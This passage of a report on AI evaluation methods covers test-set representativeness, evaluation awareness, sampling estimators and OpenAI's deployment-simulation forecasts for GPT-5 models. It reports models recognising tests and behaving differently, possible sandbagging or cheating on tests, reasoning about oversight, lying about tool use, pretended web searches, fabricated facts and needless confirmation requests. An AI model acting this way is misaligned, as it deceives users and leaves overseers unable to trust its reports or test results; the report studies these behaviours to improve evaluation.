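Dividing inputs into finer classes reveals more gaps. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses tens of thousands of classes. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, or "concepts", which another model then labels. The researchers ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and measured how strongly each concept activated. They counted 314 concepts (about 1%) as missing from all ten benchmarks, and every benchmark but one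 missed at least 30% of the concepts. One of the 314 was an assistant explaining why it needs more information, which support assistants often do.

Many of these gaps are harmless, since a mathematics test needn't cover cookery. When the team asked a model which concepts were relevant to each benchmark, it selected between 4.9% and 34.5% of them. The method compares a benchmark with the concepts inside a model, so it can't show how often users need a missing concept, and it can't detect anything the model doesn't represent. An assessor with a usage log could run the log through the same autoencoder to measure how often each concept appears in real use.

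### Comparing texts by embedding similarity

An assessor can also compare texts without defining any classes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a good embedding model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The assessor uses embeddings to measure the average similarity between tests, and between tests and real inputs. If the tests were a random sample of real use, the two averages would be about the same.

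Kaur used this check to compare two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. With neural embeddings, the average similarity was 0.19 within the benchmarks and 0.055 between the benchmarks and the real queries. An older method that compares words and gives rare ones more weight produced almost the same result (0.18 and 0.057). On two other distance measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so neither benchmark can replace the other.

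Kaur, the paper's only author, works at a security company's research lab. The gap is not surprising, since the benchmarks consist entirely of harmful requests and most people ask chatbots about other things. Kaur says the result does not measure how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks, for which no large public collection seems to exist. AdvBench could be very unlike ordinary traffic and still resemble what attackers send. The figures are therefore a reason not to use these benchmarks to estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, but a security team can't use them to judge whether its tests are realistic.

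Embeddings can reveal differences that nobody thought to make into a class, such as a customer's habit of pasting in whole error logs. But average similarity hides rare inputs. It would hardly change if the shop's test set had no injury questions, which make up 1% of its traffic. A more useful approach is to find the closest test to each real input, then read the real inputs that have no close match. Even this can miss small differences that matter. "Refund order 4415" and "refund order 4451" are almost identical texts, but the assistant must not confuse them.

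### Training a classifier to tell tests from real inputs

A third check is to mix equal numbers of test inputs and real inputs, train a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and try it on the rest. If it does no better than chance, it has found no reliable difference between them.

The best possible classifier is right with probability ½(1 + D), where D is now the difference between the two sets of complete texts. For the shop, a classifier given only the four demand classes can be right at most 70% of the time. If another classifier is given the full text and is right 90% of the time on new examples, D must be at least 80%, apart from sampling error. Low accuracy doesn't mean that D is small, because the classifier may be weak or have too few examples.

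Researchers usually report a different score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen test input as more test-like than a randomly chosen real input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A classifier can score well by using simple features such as prompt length, so its score needs to be compared with what those features achieve alone. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. It separated test texts from deployment texts with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so neither could explain the result. In the clearest cases, the researchers noticed that real prompts tended to be slightly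 shorter and tests more structured.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the role of format more strictly in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They used 5,733 prompts in which both test and real-use content appeared in benchmark format and in casual wording, so models could not tell the two apart by format. Gemma2-9B, an open model, had scored 0.676 on an ordinary set of transcripts but scored 0.508, about chance, when sorting these prompts. The best open model reached 0.622. Many of these models had mostly been recognising benchmark format.

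A difference in format is a mismatch, because a shop's customers don't write multiple-choice questions. But it may have no effect on failures, and a stray heading on every test could be enough to give the classifier a perfect score. The assessor should remove such marks, train the classifier again and see what differences remain. The same method can check simulations of real use. When Williams and colleagues had a model pick the real agent run from pairs of real and simulated runs, it mistook their most realistic simulation for the real run 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

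### When the model recognises the test

The system under test may also detect a mismatch between the test set and real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it by asking nine leading models of the time to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

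Newer models are better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts and, for each of 12 models, chose the questions that best brought out this ability. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Smaller open models are weaker at this. In Nayan and colleagues' experiments, 24 of 37 did better than chance, and the best reached 0.714. A model may also encode the difference between tests and real use internally without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with AUROCs above 0.7.

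OpenAI has compared tests with its own production traffic, which outside researchers can't do. Williams and colleagues gave complete GPT-5.2 transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs as tests, but it gave that label to only 5.38% of production conversations. By the reasoning above, D is at least 93%, so the two kinds of transcript hardly overlap. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". In most of the production conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

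The researchers also counted how often GPT-5.2's reasoning during the runs included a statement that it was undergoing an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues goals its developers don't want. They counted instances of "metagaming" too, their term for reasoning about how someone is overseeing or scoring the work.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the run a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
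| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The team then tried deployment simulation, in which a model writes the next reply to a real conversation prefix. The rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production. This is strong evidence that real prompts remove most of the cues, though it comes from the company that developed the method.

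In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model wrote. Li and colleagues found that which model had written the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like real conversations appeared. Replacing up to nine of the final messages with new ones did not remove the effect. A classifier may therefore react to the style of the replies rather than to the users' requests. To avoid this, an assessor can compare the requests alone, or use replies from the same model on both sides of the comparison.

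### How recognition can bias the failure rate

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test, even if the test set has the right topics in the right proportions. Suppose the shop's assistant takes more care with technical faults and injury questions when a prompt looks like a test, and so fails on those questions half as often. Even if the test set's class shares matched the shop's exactly, the measured failure rate would be 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.36 + 0.10 = 1.36%, instead of the 1.82% that customers experience.

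Nayan and colleagues tested how framing affected 35 open models' compliance with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The effect varied widely between models, and only 21 of 140 comparisons were statistically significant. In one of the largest changes, Qwen2-7B's compliance rose by 30 percentage points when the prompt called the situation hypothetical.

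On average, the models that Nayan and colleagues tested complied more often with plain benchmark requests than with the same requests described as real. This is evidence against their conclusion that benchmarks make models look safer than they are. But ordinary users seldom say that their situation is real, so neither version shows how the models behave in use. The experiment shows that framing can change the failure rate for the same request, but not whether a typical benchmark overstates or understates that rate.

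Li and colleagues describe how the error could be in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. On tests of ability, it may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that models' written reasoning about tests takes several forms, with different effects on behaviour. An assessor therefore can't use an overall awareness rate to decide whether to raise or lower the measured failure rate.

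Recognisable prompts are a particular problem in tests of deception. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified 37% to 100% of the prompts in four deception test sets as tests. A low failure rate on these sets could mean either that the model is honest or that it recognised the test.

### What a close match leaves unknown

Inputs that look alike can fail at very different rates. In the chemistry study described earlier, a small model failed only on substances with more than one hazard statement, though every task was to get the same thing from the same website. An embedding comparison could easily group all these tasks together. Differences in difficulty can also mislead an assessor who compares failure rates between topics. Bohacek and colleagues warn that a low score on a concept may mean the model is weak on it, or only that the concept tends to appear in the hardest questions.

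Kaur gives the general reason why a clean test result can be misleading. A system that fails on only one kind of input could pass every test but fail for almost every user if that kind is very rare in the tests and makes up nearly all of real use. Without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean result therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

A test's environment can differ from real use even when its prompts are representative. Williams and colleagues' largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Their predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one. None of the three checks would have caught this, because they compare only inputs.

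A test set that matches real use poorly can also give useful results. The equal-share test set differs from the equipment maker's profile by 35%, almost as much as from the shop's, yet it happened to give nearly the right failure rate for the equipment maker. Old conversations can also be useful for rough estimates. Williams and colleagues used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict how often newer models would misbehave, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production traffic.

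An assessor with access to production traffic can test the match directly by grading a few hundred real inputs under the same rules as the tests and comparing failure rates class by class. A large gap within a class is evidence that its tests don't represent the real inputs, even if the texts look similar. A small sample can't rule out a modest gap, particularly in a rare class.

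## Choosing test cases so that the results stand for real use

An assessor with a large log of real inputs can often afford to run the assistant on all of them, but not to have people grade all the answers. The grading budget therefore limits the number of tests, so the assessor has to choose which inputs to use. Four methods are common: take real inputs at random, fix a number for each demand class, test suspicious inputs more often, or write new inputs. Each method needs a suitable formula, called an estimator, to turn the results into an overall failure rate. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the sampling would equal the true rate.

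### Four designs and their estimators

In a uniform random sample, every demand in the log has the same chance of selection. If f of the n tests fail, the estimate is

Q̂ = f / n

This gives unbiased results for the log without defining classes, because on average the sample has the same mix of inputs as the log. But most of the tests go to common, easy requests. In 1,000 tests at the online shop, about 982 would pass.

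An assessor who fixes the number of tests per class, which statisticians call stratified sampling, selects nᵢ inputs at random from class i and counts fᵢ failures. The estimator weights each class's failure rate by its share of use:

Q̂ = Σ pᵢ(fᵢ / nᵢ)

The weighted estimate is unbiased if the shares pᵢ are right, the selection within each class is random and every class has at least one test. The number of tests in each class doesn't have to be proportional to its share in the operational profile, because the weights correct for the difference.

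Importance sampling gives each input its own chance of selection, usually based on a score that predicts failure. Suppose the log has N demands, and each draw selects demand j with probability πⱼ. Write zⱼ = 1 if the system fails on it and zⱼ = 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n draws is

Q̂ = (1/n) Σ zⱼ / (Nπⱼ)

In a uniform sample, the probability πⱼ of selecting input j is 1/N, so each failure counts once. If an input is five times as likely to be selected as in a uniform sample, its failure counts as one-fifth of a failure. Zhao points out that this correction lets tests designed to find failures also support a reliability estimate. The estimate is unbiased if the assessor knows every πⱼ and none is zero.

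A person or a model writes synthetic inputs to supplement a class that has few real examples. The estimator is the same as for fixed numbers per class, but it is unbiased only if the system fails equally often on the written inputs and the real ones. Random selection can't ensure this, because the written inputs don't come from real use. If written injury questions failed 10% of the time and real ones 20%, the shop's estimate of the overall failure rate would be only 0.1 percentage points too low, but its estimate for injury questions would be half the true rate.

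### Why every input needs a chance of selection

Suppose a score flags 10% of the shop's demands as suspicious. The assistant fails on 15% of the flagged demands and about 0.36% of the rest, which gives the same overall rate of 1.82%. The assessor draws 500 tests from each group, so a failure counts as 0.2 if the demand was flagged and 1.8 if it wasn't. The standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is then about 0.29 percentage points. With 1,000 tests sampled uniformly, it would be 0.42, and getting it down to 0.29 would take more than 2,100 tests.

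If the score were so misleading that all the failures were among the unflagged demands, the standard error would rise to 0.57 points, but the estimate would still be unbiased. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which concerns language models that label online comments, proves a general result of this kind. Provided that every comment has a positive chance of selection, the estimate stays unbiased even if the model's scores are designed, using the correct labels, to mislead. Such scores can only increase the number of human labels needed.

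If the assessor tests only flagged demands, the estimate will settle at 1.5%, however many tests the assessor runs. Dividing by πⱼ in the importance-sampling formula cancels out an input's chance of selection, so every failing input that could be selected contributes the same amount on average, but an input with no chance of selection contributes nothing, whatever its weight. The assessor also cannot tell from the results whether failures are missing. The assistant could fail on none of the unflagged demands or on all of them, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 91.5%.

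Unequal chances of selection also cause bias if the assessor ignores them. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this with PRISM, a set of conversations in which users had graded every response. The researchers oversampled responses that users had rejected, then averaged the grades without weights. The bias remained as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, because a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong number. A file of customer complaints has the same problem, and weights can't correct it because nobody knows how likely each bad answer was to prompt a complaint.

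### Dividing 1,000 tests among the shop's classes

For fixed numbers per class, the standard error of the overall rate is

√( Σ pᵢ² qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / nᵢ )

The table applies this to the shop, using the class failure rates from the earlier example.

| Division of the tests | Account | Refund | Technical | Injury | Standard error, overall | Standard error, injury questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
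| In proportion to use | 600 | 300 | 90 | 10 | 0.41 points | 12.6 points |
| Equal numbers | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.41 points | 2.5 points |
| Best for the overall rate | 375 | 373 | 217 | 35 | 0.36 points | 6.8 points |
| 250 injury questions, the rest divided as well as possible | 292 | 290 | 168 | 250 | 0.40 points | 2.5 points |

Testing equal numbers of each type of question measures the overall failure rate as precisely as testing them in proportion to use. It gives a less precise result for account questions, but a more precise one for technical faults, which cause 40% of the shop's failures. For injury questions, it reduces the standard error from 12.6 percentage points to 2.5. The proportional sample has only ten injury questions, so the assessor could hardly tell a failure rate of 20% from one of 5%.

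The division of tests that estimates the overall failure rate most precisely is called Neyman allocation. It makes each nᵢ proportional to pᵢ√(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)), so a class gets more tests if it is more common or its results vary more. The assessor doesn't know the failure rates qᵢ in advance, so has to estimate them from a small pilot or an earlier version of the system. A poor guess makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise but doesn't bias it.

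Increasing the injury questions from 35 to 250 raises the overall standard error only from 0.36 to 0.40 points, which is still slightly lower than when testing in proportion to use. An assessor can therefore test a rare, serious class heavily without losing much precision in the overall estimate, as long as the results are reweighted. Without the weights, the equal division would give the same misleading 7.6% as the company's own test set.

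These standard errors assume that the failure rates are known, but an assessor has to estimate them from the test results. There is a 29% chance that 250 account questions would include no failures. The usual formula would then treat the failure rate for 60% of the shop's traffic as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. *"You" Is Not Toxic* describes a similar problem with uniform samples of a few hundred comments. The estimate can depend on a handful of toxic comments, and ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow. When a class has few failures, the assessor needs a method designed for small counts.

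### Estimating accuracy with fewer labels

Much of the research on score-guided sampling concerns image classifiers, which output a confidence score with each answer. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, used this score in a sampler called DeepEST. It picks the first image at random. For each later test, it has an 80% chance of choosing by score, which favours clusters of images whose scores suggest a wrong answer, and a 20% chance of choosing at random from all the remaining images. The estimator then corrects for some images being more likely to be chosen than others.

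The DeepEST experiments used five pairs of networks and image sets, with 200 tests each time and 30 repetitions. LeNet5, a network that reads handwritten digits, was 98.7% accurate. A random sample found an average of 2.8 of its errors, and DeepEST found 65. The relative gain was much smaller for the least accurate network, where random sampling found 57 errors and DeepEST found 131.

The researchers describe DeepEST's accuracy estimates as about as precise as those of existing methods, but this depends on which score guides the selection of tests. The version guided by confidence alone found the most errors, but its estimates were less precise than random sampling's in all five cases, with a mean squared error 1.2 to 7 times as large. Another version, which combined confidence with distance from the training images, was more precise than random sampling in three of the five cases and found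 about two to nine times as many errors. A team that wants both a precise estimate and a long list of failures to repair may therefore have to compromise on one of them.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling designs on 11 networks, with 50 to 800 labelled test cases. Most of the designs estimated accuracy about equally well, though stratified sampling was among the three most precise in 22 of 24 comparisons and uniform random sampling in 12. The designs differed more in how many failures they found.

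A chat assistant's answers don't come with a single confidence figure, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a smaller, cheaper model answer each question ten times. They calculate the semantic entropy of its answers, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning rather than wording. They sort the questions into five groups by this measure, test a larger share of the questions in groups with less agreement, and use the stratified estimator to combine the results.

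With only 70 labels, their method reduced the mean squared error on four benchmarks by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. On average, it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision, or about 770 instead of 1,000. This saving is modest but useful when experts do the grading. It may not be the same for the open-ended requests in production traffic, because the benchmarks had answers that a program could check and the method estimated the score on the benchmark itself.

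Liu and colleagues also tried weighting each question separately, using two versions of an estimator called LURE that they adapted for generated text. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes LURE, which removes the bias that comes from simply averaging the chosen tests. A uniform sample is unbiased too, so LURE is worth using only if it reduces the variance. Neither version beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. The smaller model often had high confidence in an answer when the larger one did not, and the few such questions in the sample had weights large enough to dominate the estimate. Weighting by group is safer because all the questions in a group share a weight. The formula for dividing the budget also keeps the weights similar, since no group is tested more than about 1.7 times as heavily as another.

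Other methods use earlier models' results to predict a new model's full benchmark score from a few chosen questions. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which none of these methods consistently beat a random subset of questions when the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones, as new models often are.

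An automatic grader can also reduce the number of answers people need to grade. The assessor has it grade every answer in the log, asks people to grade a random sample, and corrects the automatic failure rate by the average difference between the two sets of grades on that sample. PPI++ and DSL are two published methods that work this way. *"You" Is Not Toxic* notes that they are unbiased if the assessor trains the automatic grader on other data and doesn't use the human grades to tune the method.

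The saving depends on how often the automatic grader is wrong. The grader in the earlier example catches every failure at the shop but marks 2% of good answers as bad. With 1,000 human checks, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.44 points, slightly worse than the 0.42 from the human grades alone. If the grader marked only 0.2% of good answers as bad, the standard error would fall to 0.14 points. An automatic grader therefore helps a lot when its errors are much rarer than the system's failures.

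### Testing around real inputs

Sampling from a log tests only inputs that someone has already sent, but a classifier may fail on an image that differs from a recorded one by a few pixels. To account for such inputs, Zhao, Huang and colleagues divide the space of possible inputs into small cells in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) and treat each cell as a demand class. The overall failure rate is again the sum of the cells' failure rates, each weighted by the cell's probability in use.

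Each cell must be small enough that all its inputs have the same correct label. The researchers estimate a suitable size from the smallest distance between known examples with different labels. They estimate each cell's probability by smoothing the distribution of existing data, and its failure rate by testing random points inside it.

In the simplest example, a network classified points in a square, which was divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate of the cells was 0.30%, but weighting them by use raised it to 0.49%, because the network made most of its mistakes near the border between the two categories, where most points also fell. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, weighting instead reduced the average from 10.7% to 3.7%.

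The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an input. For MNIST, the researchers compressed the images and tested only the 170,000 most probable cells, which would take about 20 hours at their reported speed. They suggest counting untested cells as failures or giving them an average failure rate. When a cell contains no labelled example, the method takes the majority vote of the network's own answers as the correct label, so it counts a network that is consistently wrong in that cell as right. The researchers acknowledge that people may have to label these cells.

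Dong, Huang and colleagues extended the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. The method is harder to apply to language, where changing one digit of an order number changes the correct answer. Rewording a request is the nearest equivalent to changing a few pixels, but Zhao argues that rewordings can be used to estimate a failure rate only if the assessor knows that they preserve the request's meaning and how often users write that way. He suggests looking for evidence in users' own edits and in the different ways they phrase the same request.

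The profile can also guide the search for faults. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that makes a model fail. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes concentrating on those with a relatively high chance of occurring in use, called operational adversarial examples. Realistic examples that are very rare don't qualify. For the support assistant, a common misspelling of a product's name would qualify, but an odd string of symbols that nobody types would not.

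The plan has five steps. The developer estimates the operational profile, selects inputs that are both common and likely to cause failures, generates natural variations of them, retrains the model on the failures, and measures its reliability again. The last four steps repeat until the model is reliable enough. The paper is a proposal without experiments. It leaves out deliberate attacks because a probability distribution describes an attacker's behavior poorly, so a security team needs separate tests.

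### Signs of a misleading sample

**Near-duplicates.** A tester may write 100 requests and have a model reword each one nine times to make 1,000 tests. If all ten versions of a request pass or fail together, the 1,000 tests give only as much information as 100, and the standard error at the shop's failure rate is 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.42.

Dependence between tests can also make a run without failures look like much stronger evidence of reliability than it is. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure makes the next more likely. A system that fails on one demand in a thousand has a 0.7% chance of passing 5,000 independent tests. With the same overall failure rate, but a 90% chance that each failure is followed by another, the paper's formula gives a 61% chance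 of passing all 5,000.

When test cases are not independent, failures usually cluster around the same source request, user or document. To measure the effect on the confidence interval, the assessor can resample whole clusters instead of single tests and see how much it widens. Deleting repeated requests from a real log is the wrong remedy, because a question asked by fifty customers should count fifty times.

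**Unstable weights.** If a test design is 20 times less likely to select an input than uniform sampling is, a failure on that input counts as 20 failures. In a sample of 1,000, that one input would add two percentage points to the estimated failure rate, more than the shop's entire failure rate. Guerriero and colleagues saw such jumps in one of their designs whenever the sample included an image that the network had confidently misclassified. In a few cases, the design's estimate had a smaller error with 50 tests than with 800.

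A standard check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses it for a system that samples online posts by a risk score but never treats the score as a label. In the earlier example with weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the effective sample size is about 610, so the 1,000 tests would be roughly as informative as 610 equally weighted tests if the score had nothing to do with failures. The effective sample size can look high until a rarely drawn input with a large weight turns up, so it is safer to limit the weights in advance. DeepEST does this by choosing 20% of its tests at random, so no failure can count as more than about five.

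Injury questions written by a model can be too tidy, and as unlike real ones as benchmark prompts are. Comparing failure rates on written and real questions from the same class would reveal the problem, but this is hard when real ones are scarce. Suppose the assistant fails on 10% of 250 written questions and would fail on 20% of real ones. It would probably fail on one, two or three of ten real questions, which is compatible with either rate. With 100 real questions the difference would usually be clear, but the shop would have to log about 10,000 demands to collect that many.

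## Replaying past conversations with a model before its release

A developer whose product is already in use can also test an unreleased model on conversations that people had with the current one. The developer cuts each conversation off just before a reply and has the new model write that reply. Williams and colleagues tested this method, called deployment simulation, on OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic. The conversations are a uniform random sample of real use, but they come from the old model's users, so the estimate is a forecast for the new model's users. The developer can check the forecast after the release.

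### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent production traffic and keeps everything in the conversation up to and including each message. This is the conversation prefix.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
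4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the grader, and records the rate of each misbehaviour as the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's production traffic and compares the rates with the forecasts.

In the last step, the developer checks whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

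Because the method samples messages, a conversation with 20 user messages is 20 times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. The forecast is therefore a failure rate per reply, and a shop that counts a whole billing dispute as one demand can't use it directly. If each dispute takes ten replies and 0.2% of replies fail, the share of disputes with at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.2%, if every reply in an affected dispute fails, to 2%, if no dispute has more than one failure.

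### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering.

The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to consumer chat without attached files, and a company that runs contracts through the API learns little from them about its own failure rate.

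The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation, whether simulated or real.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, so only GPT-5.4 was a real test. They registered a first set of forecasts for it on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered a second set, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Hindsight about the results therefore can't explain the second set's accuracy, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the first set. OpenAI's announcement of the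 research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the later update.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the test set built from prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, on the nine of the 20 behaviours that the set covers. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes that large.

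Three of the Challenging Prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test set predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the Challenging Prompts 7 of 10. The simulation still looks better, but ten cases are too few to tell by how much.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 20 behaviours in each of three releases (60 pairs), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. Using the published GPT-5.4 rates alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the simple guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Both have a median error of roughly 1.5-fold.

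These are some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
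| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though that rate more than tripled. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches described earlier. That forecast was 21 times too low, while reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have given a figure about three times too low. For eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, the forecast was below the actual rate, which made the model look safer than it was.

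The registered test of accuracy used a score for how surprising the real counts are under a given forecast. If K of N replies show a behaviour and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the no-change guess on 11 of 20 behaviours, but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the study gives no support to the claim that it is the better forecaster overall. The average depends heavily on a few behaviours. Poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the good one for lying about tools, and the other 17 nearly cancelled out.

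The simulation outperformed the no-change guess mainly on behaviours whose rates changed substantially. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is to be expected, because the no-change guess starts from real production data and is nearly perfect when the rate stays the same, whereas the simulation always introduces errors of its own. However, developers don't know in advance which behaviours will change, and the no-change guess can't warn them.

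The simulation's rates were closer to the real ones than estimates from the Challenging Prompts were for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). This comparison is fragile because the team converted test-set scores into production rates by fitting a line for each behaviour through the results of just three earlier models. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which corresponded to 0.7 cases per 100,000 on the fitted line, but the real rate was 11.4.

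The p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers found and corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. One was a mistake in these fitted rates, and the other was entering GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured the simulation. Before the corrections, the simulation was ahead of the no-change guess on average and beat the Challenging Prompts more convincingly (p = 0.006). The first forecasts, made before the release, did not significantly beat either. Williams and colleagues publish all three sets of results and say that nobody should treat the win over the Challenging Prompts as confirmatory.

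### Old conversations or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users behave differently from the old model's, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. The team separated the two with an extra simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own production traffic. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) for the real rate in production. Then

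r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total error of the forecast. The first bracket measures the error from using old conversations, since the model and the environment are the same and only the prefixes differ. The second measures the error from simulating the environment, apart from chance, since the same model receives the same kind of traffic in simulation and in reality. If one bracket is above 1 and the other is below 1, the two errors partly cancel.

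The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The total error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed this.

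This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't collect future users' messages in advance. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only a few months apart and had similar uses and users. The error from old prefixes, small here, may be larger for a release that changes what the product is for. The team also thinks sampling only the latest traffic could have reduced the error it measured, since rates shifted even within a single model's deployment.

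Before a release, a developer can measure the error that comes from the simulated environment by simulating the model already in production and comparing the result with its real rate. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 cases per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0. Assuming the simulation misses the same proportion for the next model, the forecast for GPT-5.4 should rise from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. But the correction isn't dependable. Across all nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, it improves four forecasts and leaves the other five the same or worse.

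### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

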